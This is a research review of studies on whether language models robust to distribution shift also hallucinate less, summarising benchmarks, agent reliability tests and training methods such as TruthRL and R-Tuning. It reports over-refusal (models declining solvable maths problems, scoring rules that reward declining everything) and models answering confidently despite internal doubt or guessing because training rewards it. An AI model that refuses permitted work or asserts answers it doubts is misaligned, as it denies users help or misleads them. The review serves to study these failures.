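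Penalties for errors can favor models that refuse too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the *Nature* test scored below 0 without the consistency check, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them by scoring 0. But it would also score 0 when errors carry no penalty, compared with 71 for Gemini 3 Pro. Testing at several penalty levels would therefore reveal the excessive refusal, whereas a leaderboard with a single high penalty might rank that model first.

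In practice, many models hardly respond to stated penalties. The four models in the *Nature* test generally declined more questions as the threshold rose. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 leading models typically declined less than 1% of questions in mathematics, medicine and science, even with penalties as high as 100. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, yet error rates stayed above 10%. The two studies used different questions, models and wording, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

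Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should make a model abstain more often, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An open-rubric benchmark therefore has to report both how often a model abstains and how that rate changes with the threshold.

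The theory explains errors about supplied text less well. The general theorem covers them, because the prompt can include a document and the set of errors can include any false statement about it. But the singleton floor doesn't apply when the document contains the fact. A model that misreads a date also may not be uncertain about it, and in that case a reward for declining would do little to prevent the error. *Paper close reading* makes a similar point about a sign error in solving an equation. The preprint notes that web search may not help with miscounted letters or other errors about the prompt.

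### What the argument predicts

The theory gives a reason to expect a weak link between capability and some hallucination rates. Let A be a model's accuracy and g its hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Then

share of all questions answered wrongly = g · (1 − A).

Greater capability raises a model's accuracy (A), but the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer (g) depends largely on what training rewards. If developers reward only accuracy, g tends toward 100% however much the model knows. Two models that always guess, with accuracies of 40% and 70%, give 60 and 30 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model with 40% accuracy and a g of 25% gives only 15, half as many as the more capable model.

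OpenAI adds that a small model can sometimes detect its limits more easily than a larger one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in the language, while one with a little ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

Unless we know what each developer rewarded, this prediction is compatible with almost any pattern of guessing, including both GPT-5's frequent guesses on AA-Omniscience and Gemini 4 Argon's rare ones. The theory explains why g need not fall as models improve, but it doesn't predict g for a particular model.

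Scoring incentives explain even less about distribution shift. The preprint lists shift as a separate cause of error and gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Kalai and colleagues suggest that unusual prompts like this can produce wrong answers in some models, although a model familiar with trick questions about equal weights of different materials might be expected to cope. Their theorem assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. They expect more errors when this assumption fails, but don't derive how many more or which models will be most affected. Incentives also don't explain why GPT-4 almost always solved one version of the Alice problem and almost never solved another, since the scoring rule was the same for both.

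The confidence-threshold rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate, and shift can also make that confidence inaccurate. Moon asked the small models whether their own answers were correct, adjusted the resulting confidence using one set of factual questions, and applied a 75% threshold to another set. When the confidence was adjusted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. With the datasets swapped, they were too cautious, though at a 50% threshold they still scored better than with the "I abstain" instruction.

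## What studies that measure both in the same models find

Moon changed only the set of questions, and the same small models became either too ready or too reluctant to answer. A distribution shift can therefore disturb a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Researchers have to measure both robustness and hallucination in the same models to learn whether those that cope well with new conditions also make fewer false claims. Few have done so, and most of those measured a related property instead of hallucination, such as truthfulness on a fixed test or confidence in having finished a task.

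### Thirty models in 2022

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) was an early attempt to score many qualities of the same models under the same conditions. It covered 30 models from 12 organizations on 16 core tasks. To measure robustness, it altered each question in several ways, such as adding typos, and counted the model's worst result.

Accuracy and robustness correlated strongly across the tasks. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that can't answer a question can't answer every version of it. There were large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after the alterations.

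OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the best accuracy and robustness on the core tasks. It also had the highest TruthfulQA score, 62.0%, while the second-best model, from Anthropic, scored 36.2%. The Anthropic model and TNLG v2 had similar accuracy on most tasks. TNLG v2 was much better at recalling facts (34.3% against 22.3% on the WikiFact test) but scored lower on TruthfulQA. The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, and better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science test.

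Much of this is out of date because, apart from some small OpenAI models, only two of the 30 had been trained to follow instructions, as nearly all current assistants are. Ren, Basart and colleagues later found that TruthfulQA scores correlate with general capability about as strongly as scores on an ordinary ability test do, so text-davinci-002 may have led on both measures because it was the most capable model. The robustness score also includes ordinary accuracy, so its strong correlation with accuracy provides little evidence about effective robustness.

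### Agents under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 much newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web searches, files or calculations, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The study used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and an agent succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

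Each model attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The tests then changed one thing at a time:

- Wording. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Faults. One tool call in five ran into a simulated problem, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Formats. The tools used different field names, date formats or layouts for the same information.

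The robustness score for each change is the ratio of accuracy under the change to ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

To measure confidence, Rabanser and colleagues showed each model the record of its own work and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it was of its result. They sorted the ratings into bands and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in band b and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% sure on half its tasks and solves 60% of them, and is 50% sure on the other half and solves 40%. Its average error is 20 points, so it scores 0.80. Discrimination is again the AUROC, here for telling successes from failures.

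The overall reliability score averages robustness, predictability and consistency (how similar repeated runs are). Over 24 months of releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The small gain in the overall score is more notable because its predictability part is based on the Brier score, which usually improves when accuracy does.

Most models scored close to the maximum on the tests of faults and altered formats. The fault test may have been too easy to show differences between them. In the published pseudocode, the test program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments worked this way, an agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, it would see at least one error about 19% of the time.

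The models differed much more clearly in how they handled rewording. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline request in τ-bench allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude family. Discrimination also tended to improve on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers worked no better than discarding answers at random for most models, and it helped modestly only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A company could therefore know roughly how often its agent fails without being able to tell which bookings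 to check.

Calibration and robustness both generally improved with model size. This is evidence against treating either as simply separate from capability, and it would tend to make the two rise together in a broad sample of models. Smaller models were often as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so. On harder GAIA questions, calibration and discrimination got slightly worse, while robustness showed no systematic pattern. These results only hint at how the dimensions are related, because Rabanser and colleagues report no correlations between them and list their interaction as a question for future research.

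The faulty τ-bench tasks show how easily a test can create an apparent difference between predictability and robustness. Removing them improved predictability for almost every model but did not reliably improve robustness. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The same error lowers accuracy both before and after rewording, so it has less effect on the ratio between the two accuracies, which measures robustness.

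None of these scores is a hallucination rate. An agent that books the wrong flight and is 90% sure it succeeded is overconfident, but it may not have invented any facts. Another agent could reach the right answer on GAIA and support it with a made-up source. A model checked the GAIA runs for safety violations, including false or fabricated information, but Rabanser and colleagues don't report how often it found that violation.

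### Unstable guesses and stable errors

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) examined the connection more directly in *Rethinking Hallucinations* by checking whether a model's individual answers stay the same when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. They call it prompt multiplicity when several prompts produce similar accuracy but different answers to particular questions. They tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

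The study measures the effect in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least one version of the prompt changes the model's answer. Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt for a given question produce the same answer. The table gives approximate ambiguities for the largest models in the study.

| Benchmark | What changed | Versions | Ambiguity |
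|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Order of the example questions in the prompt | 50 | 17% to 23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | Wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | around 40% |
| Med-HALT (medicine) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 31% to 60% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed between versions. Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model, answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, varying by less than half a point, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. A ratio like the one Rabanser and colleagues use would make this model look almost perfectly robust.

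The 60% figure may make the model sound more erratic than it is. If a model gave its usual answer 95% of the time, independently for each version, at least one of 20 versions would still produce a different answer on 64% of questions. Self-consistency is a fairer measure because a single odd answer barely affects it. Ganesh and colleagues call a question stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. A model that switches between two answers has to give one of them in about 89% of versions to reach that level.

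This threshold divides a model's results into three groups: stable correct answers, stable errors, and everything else, labeled randomness. A correct answer that depends on the order of the options counts as randomness, because another order could have produced a wrong one. Models gave stable correct answers to only about 15% to 20% of TruthfulQA and Med-HALT questions, although their accuracy was 25% to 30%.

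Most of the errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but Parks is far better known. Errors on Med-HALT were much more random. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, while the Instruct version repeatedly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

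Random guesses and stable errors need different remedies, because rephrasing the question can expose a guess but makes a stable error look more trustworthy. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four common uncertainty scores on the three benchmarks. The average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. None of those six was on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable. They conclude that such methods detect consistency and not correctness. This slightly overstates the result for the other two benchmarks, where average scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers in six of eight combinations.

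Adding Wikipedia search reduced errors overall but turned some stable errors into unstable answers, because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents.

The study reworded only the Wiki-FACTOR questions and, in the retrieval experiment, those from the fact-checking set FEVER, and nobody checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning. The multiple-choice format made the models pick an answer, so the results don't show how often they would have produced a false one on their own. All the models are several generations old.

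### When unfamiliar inputs lead to invented answers

Those experiments changed only how the question was presented. In another kind of shift, the questions are about people, places or events that the model's training data never covered. If the model answers anyway, the shift has directly caused a hallucination.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 types of fact. They asked, for instance, who runs Dalete Systems, which constellation contains the star Bolo-03459 and which country Tedoso Hall is in. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five of the names as possible matches for real entries. The right response was to decline, and any specific answer counted as a hallucination.

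How often a model made something up depended on the type of fact. Lu and colleagues suspected that for some types, models learn a general rule that leads from any subject to a plausible answer. They looked for such rules in the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that stand for a subject or an answer:

1. Take real examples of one type of fact, such as landmarks and their countries, and record the representation s of each subject and o of each answer.
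2. Use three-quarters of the examples to fit a single linear rule, ô = Ws + b, which predicts the answer's representation from the subject's.
3. Apply the rule to the remaining examples and measure how much closer it gets to the true answer, as the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o). The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If the predicted representation has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the subject's own representation has a cosine of 0.1, the improvement is 0.7. In the paper's examples, the country of a landmark scored 0.94 and the constellation of a star 0.92, while a person's father scored 0.69 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

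The models invented answers more often for types of fact that scored higher. The correlation across the 15 types was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. It was 0.90 for a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. With only 15 types, a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.84.

The number of plausible answers could be a simpler explanation for part of the result. There are few countries and constellations, so a model can always name a likely one, but an unknown executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict hallucination after they allowed for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. They also did not alter the representations to test whether the models' answers would change, so the evidence is only correlational.

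The models answered questions about real subjects more accurately for types of fact with higher linearity. The same internal structure may therefore help a model answer correctly about a familiar landmark and also make it more likely to assign a country to a landmark that does not exist. Training also affects how often a model declines to answer. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B declined about 34% of the questions about invented subjects, and the Instruct version declined about 80%.

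Events after the end of a model's training data are a different kind of unfamiliar input, because they really happened and users are likely to ask about them. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no overlap with the reference) to 2. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for dates after which a model's scores dropped sharply, which suggest where its training data end.

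| Model | Declined, before the drop | Declined, after it | Wrong, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.4% | 12.6% | 73% to 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.9% | 32.2% | 49% to 68% |
| Grok 4 | 6.5% | 77.0% | at most 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7%, later 46.8% | 95.1% | at most 5% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures. Gemma's average score after the drop was 0.14, so at most 14% of its responses can have earned a point or more. It declined to answer another 12.6% of the questions, so at least 73% of its responses were answers with nothing right in them. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. It already declined almost half the questions about the period between them, including some that it might have answered correctly.

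Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more prone to hallucinate about recent events, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 declined to answer more often than the small one (46%). But Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, declined 92% of the time. Models also can't simply compare an event's date with the end of their training data, because they may have that end date wrong. Grok 4 gave it as November 2023, about a year too early.

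Some wrong answers about recent events are out of date, such as the claim that the boxer George Foreman, who died in March 2025, is still alive. Under Bang and colleagues' narrower definition, only an invented answer, such as a false date of death, would be a hallucination.

How a model treats one kind of unfamiliar input poorly predicts how it will treat another. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, models were more cautious about invented papers than about obscure real ones. Agnimo and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates on four tasks, one of which used invented things, and the ranking of the estimates changed substantially between tasks and between models. An operator who tunes a warning signal on invented names can't assume it will also work for rare facts or recent news.

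### Where the two properties meet

The share of questions a model answers wrongly is g(1 − A), where A is its accuracy and g is the fraction of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. A distribution shift can change either A or g, but robustness scores measure only the change in A. The next table shows three invented models that each answer 80 of every 100 familiar questions correctly and the other 20 wrongly.

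| Response to the shift | Accuracy after | Robustness gap | g after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses accuracy and keeps answering | 60% | 20 points | 100% | 40 |
| Loses accuracy and declines more | 60% | 20 points | 25% | 10 |
| Keeps its accuracy and keeps answering | 80% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The first two models are equally robust, but one makes four times as many false claims as the other after the shift. The third is perfectly robust but still makes twice as many false claims as the second. On recent news, Gemma 3 4B resembles the first model and Claude Sonnet 4 resembles the second. The stable errors on TruthfulQA resemble those of the third.

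The two properties are therefore distinct, but a shift that lowers accuracy also creates more opportunities to hallucinate. How many of these lead to false claims depends on whether the model detects that the situation is unfamiliar. For example, an agent whose search tool fails could report that a source was unavailable or make up its contents. Rabanser and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their robustness ratio counts them the same if the final answer is wrong.

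The best response also depends on the kind of shift. If a question is only reworded, the model still has the knowledge it needs and should give the same answer, so declining would be a failure of robustness. The model usually lacks the knowledge to answer questions about events after its training data ends, and without a search tool, declining is the best it can do. Training a model to be more cautious could therefore make it worse on reworded questions and better on questions about later events, so a single correlation between robustness and hallucination is unlikely to hold for every shift.

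To measure the relationship between robustness and hallucination properly, researchers would have to record right, wrong and declined answers from the same models before and after each kind of shift. HELM and the agent study both come close because they test the same models under several conditions, but neither reports how many of the additional failures were false claims and how many were admissions that the model did not know.

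## What happens to one when the other is improved

Finished models differ in size, training data and age, so a difference in their scores could have many explanations. Training one model in several ways and comparing the results is a cleaner test. Most such experiments try either to improve robustness or to reduce hallucination, and measure only the one they target. A few also test the model on data unlike its training data, which provides some evidence about both.

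### Rewarding "I don't know"

In ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions, a right answer gets a high score and every other response gets a low one, so declining to answer is no better than being wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this scheme as an error penalty of 1, which is also the penalty in the AA-Omniscience net score.

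The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and compares them with one another. It calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group,

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The table shows what happens to a single "I don't know" in a group of four responses.

| The other three responses | Advantage if declining scores −1 | Advantage if declining scores 0 |
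|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| One right, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| All right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With the middle score, the same rule encourages the model to decline questions it keeps getting wrong and to answer those it can. Without it, declining never has an advantage, and models trained without the middle score almost stopped declining.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three question sets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory. All figures are percentages of questions, and the last three columns are averages over the three new sets.

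| Further training | CRAG, right | Wrong | Declined | New sets, right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 55.9 | 14.6 |
| Two scores (right or not) | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 0 |
| Three scores (TruthRL) | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 49.7 |

TruthRL reduced hallucination without any visible gain or loss in robustness to new question sets. It cut wrong answers by more than half on both the familiar and the new questions, but the gap in accuracy between them barely changed, from 10.6 points to 10.3. The gap partly reflects difficulty, since MuSiQue requires the model to combine several facts and is hard for every model. The study doesn't test rewordings of the same questions.

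The trained model declined about half of the new questions, but it could not have answered most of those anyway. Compared with the version trained only for accuracy, it gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 new questions. Someone who would give up one right answer to avoid seven wrong ones should prefer it. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost more accuracy. Its average over all four sets was 18.6% after TruthRL, compared with 22.7% before and 28.6% after training for accuracy alone.

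If declining scores r, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG, this time giving Llama retrieved documents.

| Score for declining | Answer if more than | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% sure | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% sure | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

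Moving from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones per 100 questions. The next step removed only 3.6 wrong answers but 6.1 right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a moderate reward for declining to answer reduced errors without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Whether learned caution carries over

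A model could learn to decline a certain style of trivia question without learning anything general about its own limits, so Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The comparison included R-Tuning, an older method that samples many answers to each training question and, if none is right, trains the model to answer "I don't know."

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
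|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| TruthRL | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| R-Tuning | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |

R-Tuning has the lowest error rate in the table, but it made the model decline problems it had been able to solve. The model became cautious in mathematics too, mostly without good reason. TruthRL's rise in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the model trained with it kept its mathematical ability.

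Other experiments give mixed results. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. It did both more often than the original model across eight domains, with a modest loss of accuracy in some safety-sensitive ones. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about facts that change over time, then tested them on other subjects. Training on example answers produced somewhat more correct abstentions on those subjects, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident, and the paper concludes that the ability to abstain is hard to transfer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion for instruction tuning, and evidence that later fine-tuning can erode learned abstention.

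Reinforcement learning helped in one study and hurt in another, so the choice of algorithm alone can't determine the outcome. The scoring rule and the mix of training questions probably matter more. *CalibraRL* (2026) scores answers for correctness and adds a penalty for badly judged confidence, which reduced calibration error by an average of 31% across two small models and three question sets. All these experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over to those.

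### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro improved accuracy without lowering the hallucination rate. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 53%, well above its predecessor's. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that both models had a hallucination rate of 88%, measured as a share of the questions they didn't answer correctly. Google's own tests also showed a gain in knowledge, with the newer model's error rate 35% lower on questions answered from memory and 55% lower on questions answered with web search (Google DeepMind, 2025).

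The next upgrade did the opposite. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports the same 53% accuracy for the new model but a hallucination rate of 50%. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures and ignore partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | about 41% | about 44% |
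| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 50% | about 24% | about 31% |

3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than its predecessor, with no visible loss of knowledge. Guessing less did not weaken it elsewhere, since it also led six of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index at its release. It did not need longer reasoning either, as it used only about 2% more tokens than its predecessor to complete the index.

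None of the published comparisons covers reworded questions or other shifted data, so they don't show whether robustness changed between 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The upgrade shows that a developer can reduce guessing while holding accuracy steady, but Google changed many things at once, so it's unclear which change in training was responsible.

### Training models to reason

Reasoning models handled the altered Alice puzzles much better than ordinary models did. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they are also better at recognizing questions that have no definite answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and others leave out necessary information. The researchers created mathematics questions of the last kind by deleting everything before the final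 question. The GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips, for example, would be cut to a question about her total sales, with no numbers. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model refrains from giving a definite answer.

Two of the tested models were existing models that developers had trained to reason. s1.1-32B came from Qwen 2.5 32B, and DeepSeek-R1's 70-billion-parameter Llama version came from Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less than the originals on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. They often invented numbers that were missing from a problem and then solved it.

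Another test varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised accuracy on the answerable questions, but it did not improve abstention on the shortened GSM8K problems and worsened it on another set of unanswerable word problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. A language model judged all the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences in these scores are unreliable.

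The same two reasoning models did far better on the Alice friends puzzle than the largest ordinary models did on puzzles of that type. Training for reasoning seems to have improved one kind of robustness and worsened abstention in the same models. The comparison is indirect, because the ordinary models are not specifically the two that developers trained further to make these reasoning models. The gain in robustness was also uneven, since s1.1-32B lost more accuracy than the other reasoning models on ThinkBench's older AIME problems.

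Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on answerable questions tended to abstain less on questions about events too recent to be in their training data, but more on the shortened GSM8K problems. Whether more accurate models are more cautious therefore depends on why the question is unanswerable.

The models may recognize that they shouldn't answer a question and answer it anyway. Their reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they answer both. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, without many more unnecessary refusals.

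OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in April 2025, in its system card (a safety and performance report) for o3 and o4-mini. PersonQA, the company's test of facts about public figures, gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

Compared with o1, o3 gave more right answers and about twice as many false ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucination on 37% of them and o3 on 8%, so o3's extra attempts added to both totals. All three models in the table are reasoning models, so it can't show what reasoning training does to an ordinary model, although these figures are often taken as evidence that reasoning causes hallucination.

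Results for more recent models don't support a general rule. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Argon had its lowest hallucination rate, 4%, at its high reasoning setting, where it used more than twice as many output tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 also reasons at length, but its rate is about 69%. Fortune reported that OpenAI later restored its original hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which put Astra's at about a third of Sol's. In HalluWorld, however, extra reasoning made two Claude models worse at predicting events. Current reasoning models can be very cautious or very ready to guess, which suggests that the incentives used alongside reasoning training matter more than reasoning itself.

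### Fine-tuning on new facts

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own material to teach it new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the training questions had answers the model didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously been able to answer, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Errors also increased on types of fact absent from the fine-tuning data. Stopping the training early prevented most of the increase in errors, because by then the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

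A possible explanation is that such training teaches the model to guess as well as teaching it facts. The model's earlier training gives it little basis for the correct answer to an unfamiliar question, so a model that imitates enough of these answers learns to produce a specific name or date whether or not it has any basis for one.

Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama on the correct answers to the CRAG questions, including the many it could not already answer correctly. Averaged over the four question sets, the share of questions answered wrongly from memory rose from 53% to 75%, and the share answered correctly fell from 32% to 25%. They describe this kind of training as raising both accuracy and hallucination, but in their results accuracy rose only when the models also received retrieved documents.

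Accuracy far from the training data fell even more, from 83.0% to 16.3% on GSM8K, with no increase in abstention. The CRAG training used bare answers, which may have taught the model to skip the working that mathematics problems need. New facts are probably not the main reason for the drop. A variant trained on the model's own written reasoning kept 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore both damage robustness and increase hallucination, possibly for different reasons.

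Replacing the answers a model doesn't know with "I don't know", as R-Tuning does, removed much of the added hallucination. Wrong answers fell to 34% of questions on average across the four sets, but right answers also fell, to 20%, and the model became useless for mathematics.

### Retrieval and search

Retrieval is another way to supply missing facts. It gives the model documents and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model can then read an answer instead of recalling it, which should help most with recent events and obscure details. Retrieval also gives the model something to rely on when the documents don't contain the answer. Wei and colleagues tested the same models with and without retrieval. The figures are percentages averaged over the four question sets.

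| Model | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.7 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

With documents, Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The original Llama gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones, because it declined less often. The effect was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama's right answers there rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%, while its wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. A search that finds only some of the needed facts may lead a model to answer more questions without getting many more right.

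The two remedies work well together. In the last row, retrieval added 13 points of accuracy to the model that had learned to decline, without raising its error rate. An agent that decides what to search for needs similar training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that scoring such agents only as right or wrong gives them no reason to stop when a search fails. Its method gives a larger reward for refusing questions the agent seldom gets right. Apart from some adjustments, the reward for refusing is 0.2 on a question the agent usually solves 80% of the time and 0.8 on one it solves 20% of the time. A further penalty keeps the agent from refusing everything.

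Training a model to follow documents more closely could lower its hallucination rate on tests of faithfulness but raise it on tests of factual truth when the documents contain errors. For example, a model that repeats a false founding year from a retrieved page is faithful to the page even though its answer is wrong.

Ganesh and colleagues found that search can also make answers depend more on how a question is worded, when paraphrases retrieve different documents. Retrieval may therefore reduce hallucination but add a source of sensitivity to wording that a test with only one version of each question would miss.

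### Training for consistent answers

One way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, and its answers became more consistent. But BERT fills in missing words and can't decline to answer, so the result is only weak evidence about hallucination in a chat model. Yuan and colleagues tried general-purpose robustness methods on BOSS and found little benefit, but BOSS doesn't measure hallucination.

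Whether consistency makes a model more truthful depends on which answer it settles on. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded in many different ways, and training then makes it always answer each question with the answer it used to give most often.

| Questions | Wordings answered correctly, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 20%, with one wrong answer dominating | 0% |

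Average accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the model makes fewer errors in total, and it becomes perfectly robust to rewording. But it now gets the last 20 questions wrong in every wording, so neither rephrasing them nor the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used would catch these errors.

The outcome would be worse for a model that starts with many stable errors, as the models in Ganesh and colleagues' study did on TruthfulQA. Training every wording toward a verified answer avoids the problem, but only for questions whose answers the developer already knows. For other questions, it would be safer to train the model to abstain consistently when its answers to different wordings disagree. A proper test of such training would count stable errors before and after it, since overall accuracy doesn't show them separately.

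### Hallucination detectors on unfamiliar data

A hallucination detector is meant to flag a model's false answers without changing them. Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations as it processes a text. Because the language model doesn't change, neither does its robustness, but the detector can fail under distribution shift.

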